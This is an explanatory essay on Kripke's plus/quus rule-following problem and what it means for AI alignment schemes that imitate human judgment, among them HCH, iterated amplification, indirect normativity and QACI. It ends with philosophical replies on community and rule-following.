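# Which function a finite human computes, and why it matters for AI systems trained to imitate human judgment

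## The plus and quus problem, and the idea of a person as a function

In the philosophy of language and mind, the rule-following problem is the question of what makes it true that a person was following one rule and not another that agrees with it on every case so far. Someone who has learned a rule, such as the rule for adding, has applied it to finitely many cases, but the rule covers infinitely many. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the question in his later work, and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*.

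AI researchers face a related question. Developers train AI systems on records of what people answered, chose or approved, and some plans for keeping advanced AI safe depend on a system that answers new questions as a particular person would. These plans treat the person as a function, meaning a pairing of each input with one output. The University of Notre Dame's *Kripkenstein*, a set of lecture notes on Kripke's argument, compares a function to a machine that always gives the same output for the same input. For a person, the inputs are questions and the outputs are answers. This is a simplification, since people change their minds and have bad days, but it makes the difficulty easy to state.

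Suppose the record holds ten thousand questions and one person's answers to them. Infinitely many functions reproduce all ten thousand answers but give different answers to the next question, so the record alone doesn't determine which function a learner should copy. Kripke's argument challenges the obvious solution of copying the function the person is really computing, because it casts doubt on whether there is any such function.

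### The query "68 + 57"

Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. The figure is arbitrary, since everybody has some largest number they have ever added. This person now meets the query "68 + 57", works it out, and confidently answers 125. A sceptic then makes a bizarre suggestion. Perhaps in the past the person used "+" for a different function, which Kripke names quaddition, or "quus":

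x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits quaddition as well as it fits addition. If the person meant quus all along and wants to keep using "+" the same way, the right answer is 5.

The sceptic accepts ordinary arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which "125" can be correct. It is correct arithmetically because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, whatever anyone thinks. It is correct "meta-linguistically" only if this person uses "+" to mean addition. In an example from the University of Notre Dame notes, the line "10111 + 1 = 11000" is true when written in binary and false when written in ordinary decimals, because the writer means something different by the same marks.

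Kripke admits that the quus hypothesis is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour that might be relevant. The sceptic starts with past meaning because two people who doubted what their words mean now could not hold the conversation. But if no fact settles what the person meant in the past, then no fact settles what they mean now, because the same argument applies to today's use.

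The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, retells Kripke's example of the word "table". Someone who has never thought about tables at the Eiffel Tower might have meant "tabair" by the word, which covers tables anywhere except at the foot of the tower, and chairs found there. Their past use of "table" would not rule this out. Most questions people would like an AI system to answer for them use words more like "table" than like "plus".

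Kripke described the argument as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", not as his own settled view. He thought its conclusion, that nobody means anything by any word, was intolerable. The solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf appeals to a community of speakers.

### Why a rule held in the mind does not settle it

Most people first respond that they learned addition as a general instruction, which contains nothing about 57, rather than as a list of examples. Kripke takes this response seriously, and has the speaker describe the instruction as "engraved on my mind as on a slate". The instruction for adding x and y might be to count out x marbles, then y marbles, push the two heaps together and count the result.

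The sceptic now replies that the person has counted only finitely many heaps, so by "count" they may have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless it was made by joining two heaps, at least one of which held 57 or more things, in which case the answer is 5. If "count" means "quount", the engraved instruction is a correct instruction for quaddition. The person can add a second instruction that explains counting, but the sceptic can give the words in that instruction a deviant reading too.

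The column method taught in school doesn't settle which function a person means by "+" either, because its steps also use symbols that need a meaning. The University of Notre Dame notes add the objection that many people mean addition by "+" but could not state an algorithm for it.

Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, argues that the problem remains even if the instruction is a thought with no words to misread. A thought has content only if there is a difference between its being correct and its being incorrect. One can then ask what makes it correct in some cases and not in others, just as one asked about "+". He takes this to hold even if thoughts have no inner grammar and look nothing like sentences.

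This argument works against anything that has to be interpreted before it can guide anyone, but not obviously against facts that need no interpreting, such as what the person would answer or what their brain does. Kripke argues separately against appeals to those facts, and against appeals to the greater simplicity of addition, a special feeling of meaning plus, a mental image, a basic state of meaning that nothing further explains, and the grasp of an abstract sense.

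### What an answer would have to do

Kripke sets two conditions on any fact that someone offers in reply. First, the fact must pick out the right extension, the complete set of inputs with their outputs. For "+", that set must pair 68 and 57 with 125, not with 5. Second, the fact must show why the person is justified in answering 125, so that the answer is more than a lucky guess.

Philosophers broadly accept the first condition but disagree about what the second requires. On one reading, it concerns obligation, so if I mean plus, I ought to say 125. Reiland (2024), in *Rule‐Following II*, takes it to require that a word's meaning guide the speaker and make their use of the word reasonable from their point of view. He thinks this requirement applies to speaking, which people do on purpose, but not to the most basic kind of mental representation. Doing anything on purpose already requires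 that kind of representation, he argues, so it cannot itself be done on purpose.

AI developers can ignore justification if they only want to forecast a person's replies. But most safety proposals aim for something closer to a system that gives the answer the person would be right to give, which makes justification relevant.

The most discussed reply to Kripke is dispositionalism, the view that a person's dispositions (what they would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur) fix which function they mean or follow. It faces three objections. The finitude problem is that a person has dispositions for only finitely many inputs, while addition covers infinitely many. The error problem is that people are disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions do not match the function they intend. The normativity problem is that dispositions settle only what a person would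 answer, not what they should answer under the rule.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

An example helps separate two worries. Ana, a shop clerk, has written down a thousand sums over the years, all with numbers below 57, and a program has to learn from her notebook how she adds.

Addition and quaddition both fit the notebook. This is underdetermination, where the evidence fits several functions, though a further fact may decide between them. Collecting more evidence rules out more candidates. If someone asks Ana for 68 + 57 and she says 125, her answer rules out quaddition. But it doesn't rule out a similar function that departs from addition at 1,000, and however many answers we collect, more than one function will still fit.

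Suppose that instead of the program we have an observer who knows everything about Ana, including each sum, each passing thought, the state of each neuron, and the answer she would give to any question she could live long enough to take in. This observer can consider another function, which matches addition for every pair of numbers small enough for Ana to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 beyond that. Kripke makes this argument against dispositionalism in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. No answer Ana gave or would have given counts against the new function. If nothing else about her rules it out either, then no fact determines which function she computes. This is indeterminacy, and more data cannot resolve it because there is no fact for the data to be evidence of.

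Boghossian argues that Kripke's problem is of this latter kind, even though the sceptic talks as if the issue were what the speaker can prove. Ordinary scepticism about knowledge limits what people can find out. Kripke's sceptic removes those limits, so if the speaker still cannot point to a fact that makes the difference, ignorance cannot be the explanation. Verheggen reports a continuing dispute in which Alexander Miller defends a reading like Boghossian's, while Hannah Ginsborg holds that the trouble begins with knowledge. On her account, I cannot show that my present answer fits my earlier uses of the sign, so I do not understand the sign, and so I mean nothing by it.

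Underdetermination follows from the notebook being finite, so establishing it takes no philosophical argument. It would be a problem for a learner even if Kripke's sceptic were wrong. Indeterminacy is a much stronger claim, which holds only if none of the candidate facts settles which function the person computes.

### Same answers, different steps

Ana adds in columns and carries, while Ben slides beads along a wire and counts them. Within the range they can both manage, they compute the same function by different procedures, where a procedure is the steps that produce the outputs. A reader couldn't tell from a list of correct answers which of them wrote it, but might be able to tell from their mistakes, because Ana will sometimes forget to carry and be out by ten, while Ben will sometimes miscount and be out by one. If Ana added the step "if either number is 57 or more, write 5" to her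 column method, she would have a procedure for quaddition.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined a real case, how three mid-sized language models add whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77 and 98 per cent of the 10,000 possible problems right. They represented each number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line that tracks the number's size with several circles. The position on each circle repeats after a fixed number of steps (2, 5, 10 or 100), and the circle with a period of 10 tracks the last digit. To add, the models combined the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum and read the answer from that. When the researchers overwrote part of a model's internal state with their fitted helix for a different number, the model's output shifted strongly towards the answer for that number,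 which is good evidence that the model uses the helix rather than merely containing it.

No school teaches addition this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark also note a rival analysis by Nikankin and colleagues, in which models do arithmetic with a collection of narrow heuristics and no definite algorithm. So researchers can inspect every number inside a model and agree about its outputs, but still disagree about its procedure.

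Even when a model is told how to add, a correct total is poor evidence that it followed the instructions. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave Qwen3-32B an explicit rule for adding digit by digit from the right and asked it to write out each intermediate state before the total. It got 90 of 100 sums with five-digit numbers right, but the written steps were also right in only 24 of those 90. The written steps may not match what happens inside the model, so the test does not establish which procedure it actually used.

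### Where human judgments enter AI training

Imitation learning is the most direct way to make a machine behave like a person. Developers record what a demonstrator does in a set of situations and adjust the system's parameters until its output in those situations is close to the demonstrator's. Then they run the system in new situations.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same idea to a language model that has already learned to predict a lot of ordinary text. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and further training on these answers makes similar ones more probable.

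In learning from human ratings, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one instead of writing an answer. Developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The function under study now takes a prompt with candidate answers as input and outputs a verdict.

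Each of these methods begins with a finite record and ends with a system that responds to inputs outside it. The record alone cannot have settled those responses. The design of the network, its earlier training and the way it represents its inputs all contribute. Barman and colleagues, who liken training data to the finite past use in Kripke's story, have addition results that show how large the contribution can be. They trained two versions of a small language model, Lucie-7B, on sums with numbers of up to 30 digits. One version saw plain text, and the other also received built-in information about the numbers:

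| Length of the numbers | Plain text | With added number information |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 digits | 98.6% correct | 99.1% correct |
| 31–32 digits | 13.6% | 33.6% |
| 33–34 digits | 2.3% | 8.2% |

The two models were almost indistinguishable inside the training range, but just outside it one was right more than twice as often as the other. Neither had learned a rule as simple as quaddition, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have trouble representing very long numerals whether or not it has learned the rule. The models are also small, so their scores don't show how well the best systems can do arithmetic.

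Addition is also the easy case, because anyone with a calculator can check the answer for numbers of any length. There is no comparable way to check whether a plan is wise or an apology is sincere. When a system learns such judgments from a person, that person's answers are often the only standard, so there is often nothing to check the system against in cases the person hasn't answered. Some alignment proposals extend far beyond those answers. In HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a person answers questions with help from a machine that imitates that person answering with the same help.

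## What imitation and amplification schemes ask of a human

Several proposals for safe AI define what a system should do by what a particular person would answer. They belong to imitation-based alignment, which tries to get good behaviour from an AI by having it predict or copy human answers. Paul Christiano devised most of those described here. Filan (2021), who interviewed him, says he has a doctorate in learning theory, had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, and was working at the Alignment Research Center at the time of the interview. The proposals differ mainly in what they would have the person read and think about. This difference matters for Kripke's problem because a scheme can use a human function only if that function has definite values on the inputs the scheme gives it.

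### Value as the result of a very long deliberation

In 2012 Christiano was trying to state a goal for a powerful AI as exactly as a piece of mathematics. Nobody knows how to list human values that way, so he took an indirect route. Indirect normativity, as EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it, specifies an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an article on a website for technical explanations, gives the general form as a definition of the utility of a possible world w:

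U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection

To idealize a person is to describe what they would answer with more time, memory or clarity than they have. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the idealization exact. The proposal starts with data about a person, such as brain scans or a log of their inputs and responses, and defines H as a simple model that fits the data. H then enters an imaginary environment with T, a computer that has unlimited speed and memory. There H can think for as long as it likes, and can use T to make itself comfortable, create colleagues or simulate whole worlds. At the end H outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to maximize it. The AI can affect the number because H has enough computing power to work out what the AI did.

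The AI only has to reason about how this process would turn out, much as one can know that the product of two huge even numbers is even without multiplying them. Nobody ever runs the process.

Christiano announced the idea on the forum LessWrong, in *formalizing value extrapolation*, and the replies contain some of the best objections to it. One commenter imagined replacing the brain scans in the definition with a cryptographic hash of them, a short code from which only an enormous search could recover the scans. The definition would still pick out the same H, since it can include the search. But an AI with ordinary computing power could learn nothing about people from it, not even that torture is probably bad. So a goal can be definite and still useless as guidance. Christiano's essay had suggested that an AI unable to do such reasoning itself could still recognize that humans predict each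 other well, and could borrow their models or ask them questions. The commenter doubted that either would work, because the AI would have to form a usable model of a human before it could borrow one, and people could hardly answer its questions about torture when they don't know how to define the word formally.

Another worry was that H's early choices about its surroundings would shape its later ones, so small initial differences could change the final verdict. Christiano accepted that H's values might change along the way. He wrote that H would soon realize its situation was hypothetical, and that in that position his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change.

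In Christiano's later version, in Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering*, an AI makes a series of yes-or-no choices. For each one, it asks a question-answering program which option the user would think best after considering the situation at great length. The article defines "the user" as an input-output mapping, given by examples and a rule for learning from them.

It also proves that the design wastes none of the program's ability. Suppose that the user, after deliberating, scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and then picks an option at random, with probabilities that differ by exactly as much as the scores do. Call the AI A, and take a rival, B, with a higher expected score. Let V(t) be the expected score if B makes the first t choices and A makes the rest. Over n choices, B's lead is

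V(n) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(n) − V(n−1)]

Each bracket is the gain from letting B make one more choice. Because of how the user picks, this gain equals B's probability of matching the user's pick at that point minus A's. If B's lead is positive, then on average B must predict the user's answers to these questions better than A does. A better outcome therefore requires a system that answers the questions better, and any remaining failure comes from the model of the user or from the deliberation.

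Christiano notes on Arbital that nobody can run the deliberation, so nobody can test whether the definition is reasonable. The hypothetical user would have experiences completely unlike the real user's, and might decide they were in a simulation and start behaving erratically. Developers could never give the AI training examples of the problems it has to solve. He thought such a system was more likely to fail to work than to do harm, but he saw these problems as a reason to look for schemes that train an AI on the same kind of question it will later face.

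### HCH: many short sittings instead of one long one

HCH replaces the endless deliberation with many short ones. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) asks the reader to imagine Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano first published the essay in January 2016 and called HCH the best way he then knew to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment".

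Write H(Q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he has machine M to consult. HCH is then a function that satisfies, for every question Q,

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

H describes one person in one sitting, while HCH describes the whole tree of copies. In a comment on the essay, Rafael Harth points out that the definition depends on which human sits at each point in the tree and how much time each copy gets. The time a copy spends waiting for a reply doesn't count. Changing either the human or the time can change the function. For example, someone with an hour may break up a question they would answer directly if they had a day.

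No one can build an infinite tree of perfect copies, so Christiano defines versions that people could build. For a prediction algorithm P, he defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. A reinforcement learning version uses the output of a learner that maximizes the approval of a human who can consult it, and a third version uses a prediction market's forecasts. P could also make a best guess about HCH directly, using any reasoning about what the infinite tree would conclude, whereas HCHᴾ only predicts one person's reply, given other replies it has predicted. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to predict less well than the direct guess but to be easier to build, and it can't be more capable than P.

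He did not know whether these versions would still reflect the person's judgment. If Hugh won't act on replies he distrusts, the system is less capable but more likely to serve his interests.

It is also unclear how capable the ideal tree would be. The commenter cousin_it asked about a tree with ten levels, where each person has a day and ten queries, which comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass each other pointers to longer material, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. This objection applies however much total labour the tree contains, because no copy ever learns for longer than a day.

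### A tree worked by hand

Ana, the shop clerk whose notebook contains only sums of numbers below 57, now has a machine like Hugh's. Someone asks her to add 21, 14, 18, 15, 11, 16, 10 and 20. When a list has only two numbers, she adds them herself. She splits any longer list in half, asks the machine to add each half, and adds the two answers.

| Who answers | List | Replies received | Addition | Answer |
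|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | all eight numbers | 68 and 57 | 68 + 57 | 125 |
| Copy 1 | 21, 14, 18, 15 | 35 and 33 | 35 + 33 | 68 |
| Copy 2 | 11, 16, 10, 20 | 27 and 30 | 27 + 30 | 57 |
| Copy 3 | 21, 14 | none | 21 + 14 | 35 |
| Copy 4 | 18, 15 | none | 18 + 15 | 33 |
| Copy 5 | 11, 16 | none | 11 + 16 | 27 |
| Copy 6 | 10, 20 | none | 10 + 20 | 30 |

Each person does at most one addition. This would still be true for a list of 1,024 numbers, which would need ten levels and 1,023 additions, though the sums would involve larger numbers.

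Every number on the list is below 57, and so is every number that the six copies add. Only Ana, at the top, has to add numbers outside the range of her notebook, and those numbers come from the copies. If the function learned from her notebook were quaddition, all six copies would give the same answers as before, but the tree would output 5. Delegation kept each task short, but it also produced an input that nobody chose and that her notebook doesn't cover.

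### When the definition has no unique solution

In this example, each list leads only to shorter lists, so the consultations must end. Mathematicians call such an arrangement well-founded. It guarantees that HCH has exactly one solution, because H alone determines the answers for lists of two numbers, those answers determine the answers for lists of four, and so on.

Suppose instead that Ana forwards every question unchanged and repeats the reply. Then H(Q, M) = M(Q), and the equation for HCH becomes HCH(Q) = HCH(Q), which every function satisfies, including one that answers 5 to everything. If she forwards a yes-or-no question unchanged and reports the opposite of the reply, no function satisfies the equation.

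In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it described a more sinister case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy returns it, every copy has behaved as the definition requires. Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions when the queries are not well-founded, even once H is fully specified. He said ruling out a bad solution takes work, and he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the right one.

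Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested some remedies. Hugh could answer directly whatever he can and divide only what is too complicated. He could also attach a count of how many times the question has already been divided, or the full trail of questions that led to it, so that a copy can notice when the questions go in a circle. A stuck copy could report that it made no progress. Responding to the general idea, Richard Kennaway said that if Hugh only ever delegates smaller questions, the tree gives him the answer he would have reached alone, only faster.

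This problem is separate from Kripke's. His sceptic about "+" doubts that anything determines H. Here H is determined for every question and every machine, but more than one function still fits the definition of HCH, so a complete answer to the sceptic would not rule out the bad solutions.

### Iterated amplification

Amplification means getting better answers from a person by letting them consult copies or models of themselves. Iterated amplification (or iterated distillation and amplification) is a way to train a real model towards something like HCH. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote a human answering a question with access to a model M. In the simplest form of the scheme, developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M). If the imitation were perfect, M would equal Amp(M), which is the equation for HCH.

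Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training loop. It uses a model X, which learns to answer questions, and a second model H′, which learns to stand in for the human so that the human has less to do. Four processes run side by side:

1. The human takes a question and breaks it into subquestions. X answers each one, and the human then gives a final answer. The system records every decision the human makes.
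2. H′ trains on these records to predict the human's decisions.
3. H′ takes the human's place on many new questions, again with help from X, and the system saves each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on the saved pairs. This is the "distillation" step.

At first X answers at random, so it can't help Ana add up lists of four, but she can add two numbers without help. X learns to copy those answers. Ana can then use X's sums of pairs to add up lists of four correctly, and once X learns those answers too, she can add up lists of eight. The finished model answers directly, without building a tree, and may use quite different steps from Ana's.

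Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five artificial tasks, one of which closely resembles the eight-number example. In that task, X adds up the values of a function over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern with some digits left blank. The decomposition fills the first blank with 0, then with 1, and adds the two results, so a pattern with three blanks gives a sum of eight values. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the "human", depending on the task.

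The "human" was a short program the researchers had written. They acknowledge that the experiments therefore don't show whether people can break up interesting real problems. Using a program also avoided the difficulty about finite humans, because the researchers could say what it ought to do with any input in the task.

In a real application, the human's decisions would matter much more. To compare two designs for a transit system, a person might delegate questions about cost, usefulness and risk, and then decide how much each matters. There is no outside measure of a good answer. Christiano and colleagues say the goal is implicit in how the human combines the replies, so a model that learned the wrong H would also learn the wrong goal.

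In amplification, a person only answers questions of manageable size. Given a hundred-page document, they would look at small parts of it and delegate the rest. Christiano and colleagues present this as an advantage over inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. To handle tasks beyond human ability, that method needs a model of what people would prefer if they had fewer cognitive limits. The researchers argue that data cannot identify such a model, because nobody observes people's true preferences.

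But the scheme still makes demands on H. The training questions must cover every subquestion that might come up, as well as the questions the designers care about. Because X keeps changing, the human keeps seeing new kinds of replies, and H′ has to keep learning how the human would react to them. Errors can also compound from level to level, limiting what a tree of imperfect copies can achieve.

### QACI: one real day and many imaginary ones

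Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, returns to the 2012 aim of a mathematically exact goal, but starts from something a person actually does. The AI generates a large file of random text and sends it to the user, who thinks about it for a day and sends a file back. The AI then begins to pursue its goal, which depends on what the user would have sent back if the original file had contained something else.

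Leake and Persson write this out as mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*. Their definition covers possible physical universes and uses programs to find the question file in them and swap in another of the same length. It then follows the altered world forward to find the user's answer, which carries an identifying signature. Simpler programs get more weight, so simplicity helps to choose the function, as it did in 2012. The result is a probability distribution over answers. Leake and Persson suggest opening with a request for a good way to score actions. The definition treats the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives each action open to the AI a score between 0 and 1, and the AI tries to pick a high-scoring action.

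The number of possible questions is finite but enormous. A one-megabyte file has eight million bits, so it could hold any of 2^8,000,000 different texts, and the user has replied to one. Most of the others are gibberish, but the useful ones might include notes written by the same user on another imaginary day. In Leake's outline, the user ends each such day by passing a file to the next, until on one of them the user declares the work finished. The chain of days could last for thousands of years, but each day begins with the same rested person. In the 2012 scheme, a single mind lives through the whole deliberation and may change along the way.

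Leake and Persson assume some of the parts they need, such as a suitable signature function and a reliable way to read text as mathematics. QACI defines a goal, but they do not describe an AI that could pursue it.

### The inputs each scheme needs

These proposals involve three kinds of input. The first is ordinary questions, which people could meet and answer without help. The second is questions containing machine-written answers. These are short enough for a person to handle, but part of the text comes from a model or a simulated copy and may be unlike anything the person has read before. The third is inaccessible inputs, such as unfinishable deliberation, which are too long or too hard for the person ever to process.

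| Scheme | What the human function receives | Kind of input | Could the person really respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded answers | Prompts like those in the record | Ordinary questions | Yes |
| Learning from human ratings | A prompt and two answers from a model | Machine-written answers | Yes |
| 2012 formalization | An unlimited computer and unlimited time | Unfinishable deliberation | No |
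| HCH | A question, then replies from copies | Ordinary questions at the bottom of the tree, machine-written answers above | Yes for one sitting, no for the whole tree |
| Iterated amplification | A question, then replies from the current model | Ordinary questions at first, then machine-written answers that change during training | Yes, and the system records some of the responses |
| QACI, one day | Any file of a set length | Ordinary questions or machine-written answers | Yes, but only one day ever happens |
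| QACI, a chain of days | Files passed from day to day | Machine-written answers in each link, unfinishable deliberation overall | Yes for one link, no for a long chain |

Only the 2012 formalization requires a single person's function to have values on inputs too long for that person to get through. HCH, amplification and QACI give each copy a task small enough for a person, and the combined system handles the long ones. This avoids the finitude problem only if every sitting stays within what the person can handle, including those with replies as strange as cousin_it's universal answer.

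### What became of the proposals

Christiano never considered his 2012 definition an adequate solution. He valued it as the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He later preferred to define values through real people who deliberate while their AI protects them, because an AI might be unable to reason about the abstract definition, and hypothetical people very unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions.

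Researchers still use HCH, mainly as an ideal against which to compare training schemes. Many of the approaches in *An overview of 11 proposals* build on amplification, and one adds oversight, in which the amplified human inspects the model as it trains.

In 2025 and 2026, AI products commonly have one copy of a model split up a task, hand the parts to other copies and combine the results. Usually neither a person nor a model trained to imitate a particular person decides how to split the task or combine the results. These products therefore use amplification's tree structure without its standard for what counts as a good answer.

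Training on human ratings keeps human judgment as the standard, but those judgments already depend on machine-written inputs. When an AI helps a rater by pointing out flaws in an answer, the rater is doing what Ana does at the top of her tree, with one level of copies below her. Each new model produces answers that earlier raters never saw, so a reward model trained on the old ratings has to generalize to new text.

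## The view that only shared practice fixes the rule

Suppose Ana, the shop clerk, has lived her life alone. She works out 68 + 57 and writes 125. If she is following a rule, some answers must be wrong under it, but it is hard to see what could make them wrong. She can check her working, but the check is another of her own answers, and if the two disagree, something else must determine which is right. She can go back to the instruction she remembers, but she will read it however seems right to her. In a 1980 book, the philosopher Crispin Wright argued that a person's sincere uses of a word always seem to them to fit their own understanding of it. That leaves no difference between following a rule and seeming to follow one, and without that difference there is no rule to follow.

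The argument assumes that nothing else about Ana separates right answers from wrong ones. If her dispositions, her brain's mechanism or the simplicity of addition gave her a standard that her answers could fail to meet, she would not need other people to supply one. Kripke rejected all three and turned to the community. *Normativity and Community* uses the name "community thesis" for the general claim that rules and standards of correctness can exist only within communities.

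### When we say that someone means addition

A "straight" solution to Kripke's problem would name the fact the sceptic asks for. Kripke's "sceptical solution", which he compares to David Hume's treatment of causation, concedes that there is no such fact and tries to show that ordinary talk about meaning never needed one. On Boghossian's reading, Kripke first explains what a sentence means by the circumstances in which people may assert it and what they gain from doing so, rather than by the fact that would make it true. He then describes those circumstances for sentences such as "Jones means addition by 'plus'".

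Smith may say that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree often enough with the ones Smith is inclined to give, especially in simple cases. Jones can make mistakes, as long as they look like slips in a procedure that Smith shares. If Jones starts to disagree consistently, Smith may conclude that Jones no longer means addition, even if he once did.

Once Ana has customers, they apply this test without thinking about it. If she charges 115 for goods that cost 68 and 57, they tell her she forgot to carry and go on treating her as someone who adds. If she charges 5, and insists on 5 whenever a price reaches 57, they stop believing that she means addition by "plus". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar example to explain that the practice is useful because it helps shoppers distinguish grocers who share their inclinations from grocers with "quus-like" ones.

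The customers give Ana a check on her answers, because they can disagree with her even when she feels sure, but they do not make 125 the sum of 68 and 57. Kripke denies that he is giving necessary and sufficient conditions for following a rule, since that would be a straight solution. He also admits that someone could read the word "agreement" in a quus-like way, and replies that he has to describe the practice in some language.

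Kripke concludes that a person considered in isolation cannot mean anything by a word. Boghossian, drawing on Warren Goldfarb and Colin McGinn, thinks this does not follow. Suppose Smith is drunk, or has become bad at arithmetic. It would be absurd for him to require Jones's answers to match his own. He should require this only while he adds reliably himself, but then the requirement is just that Jones usually gives the sum, which Jones could do alone. Boghossian adds that a description of how we attribute meaning could show at most that our own language is communal, not that every possible language must be.

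This objection is easiest to accept for addition, because a calculator can check Jones's answers in place of Smith. One can write the same kind of test for "sincere" (Jones usually calls sincere apologies sincere), but Smith can apply it only by relying on his own judgment or somebody else's. Other people may therefore be necessary for finding out what Jones means, even if Jones's meaning does not depend on them.

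### Does the sceptical solution undermine itself?

Kripke himself called the conclusion that all language is meaningless self-defeating. Boghossian and Anandi Hattiangadi argue that his solution does not escape it.

One could try saying that every statement about what a sentence means is false. It would follow that no sentence means anything. But a sentence has to mean something before it can be false, so the theory rules out its own truth. On the standard reading, Kripke chooses non-factualism instead, the view that statements about meaning do not try to state facts, much as some philosophers think "stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude. Boghossian finds a contradiction here too:

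1. Non-factualists say that some meaningful statements are not even candidates for truth. This makes sense only if truth is a real property. If calling a statement true were just a way of repeating it, every meaningful statement would be a candidate.
2. If truth is a real property, there are facts about which sentences have it.
3. Whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means. So if there are no facts about meaning, there are no facts about which sentences are true.

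Wright (1984) had raised a simpler objection, that a theory on which no sentence states a fact would itself state no fact. Boghossian did not find this decisive, because a non-factualist can accept it and still hold that people may assert the theory.

Hattiangadi objects to Allan Gibbard, who explains claims about meaning by the states of mind they express, such as plans. She argues that this works only if those states of mind already have content, which is what needed explaining. Gibbard replies that meaning could work the way goodness does. If being good consists in being pleasurable, there is a naturalistic account of goodness, even though the claim that goodness consists in pleasure is an ethical claim. But he would then have to say which natural property meaning consists in, which is close to what Kripke's sceptic asked.

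These objections are strongest if word meaning and thought content are either both fixed or both unfixed, as Boghossian assumed in 1989. Reiland disputes this assumption and reports that Boghossian has since changed his mind. If thoughts can have definite content even when words have no definite meaning, a sceptic about word meaning could still think that no fact fixes what words mean.

George Wilson avoids the charge differently, by denying that Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up on facts about meaning. On his reading, the sceptic refutes only "classical realism", the view that speakers first single out a property, such as being a table, and then make it the standard for every future use of a word. Wilson thinks nobody can single out a property without already having language, so no standard comes first. Speakers still mean things by their words, but what they mean "gets settled only over the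 course of time". This seems to imply that there may be no answer to whether "table" covers an object unlike any its speakers have met until they have dealt with such objects.

Kremer objects that Wilson's view risks becoming a form of subjectivism, and Alexander Miller argues that it is defeated by the same sceptical challenge it was meant to avoid. Miller's worry is especially pressing for addition, since people settle only finitely many sums in any period of time.

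### A community is finite too

If eight billion people each read one digit a second for eighty years, they would read about 2 × 10^19 digits in total, so humanity could not read a number with 10^20 digits. A function that matches addition for all shorter numbers and gives 5 for the rest therefore fits everything that everyone alive could say about sums, just as Kripke's revised quaddition fits everything Ana could say.

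In his 1980 book, Wright read Wittgenstein as holding that an individual's answers are correct or incorrect only by the standard of communal assent, and that the community itself has no standard to meet. Boghossian tests this idea on the word "horse", with a mistake that a whole community can share. On a dark night he might call a horsey-looking cow a horse, and if the cow can fool him, it can fool 17,000 people just like him. If correctness is agreement with what the community is disposed to say, "horse" means something like "horse, or cow that looks like one in the dark" rather than horse.

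Kripke can reply that he never identified the right answer with the community's answer. Wright points out that Kripke does not intend his problem for the private speaker to apply to the whole community. In *The Individual Strikes Back*, Blackburn (1984) argues that Kripke gives no basis for this difference, because he never describes anything that a public rule has and a private one lacks. If a community may follow its shared inclinations without any fact to justify them, it is unclear why Ana may not follow hers.

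### Following a rule without interpreting it

McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, thinks Kripke overlooked the passage just after the paradox, where Wittgenstein says the paradox rests on a misunderstanding because "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". If understanding a rule always meant interpreting it, there would be two bad options: either every interpretation would need another behind it, and nobody would mean anything, or some interpretation would be magically immune to reinterpretation.

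In Wittgenstein's example, a walker turns the way a signpost points without first interpreting it, because they have been trained to react that way. McDowell argues that this reaction counts as following the sign, and not just as a reflex, because it belongs to a custom of using signposts.

McDowell doesn't think anyone can build such a custom out of matching behaviour. If one person's regular noises do not amount to meaning, it is unclear how several people making the same noises could. Approval isn't enough either. He imagines someone who brings a yellow flower and defends the choice by saying that all the bystanders approved, but the order was for a yellow flower, not for one that everyone would approve of.

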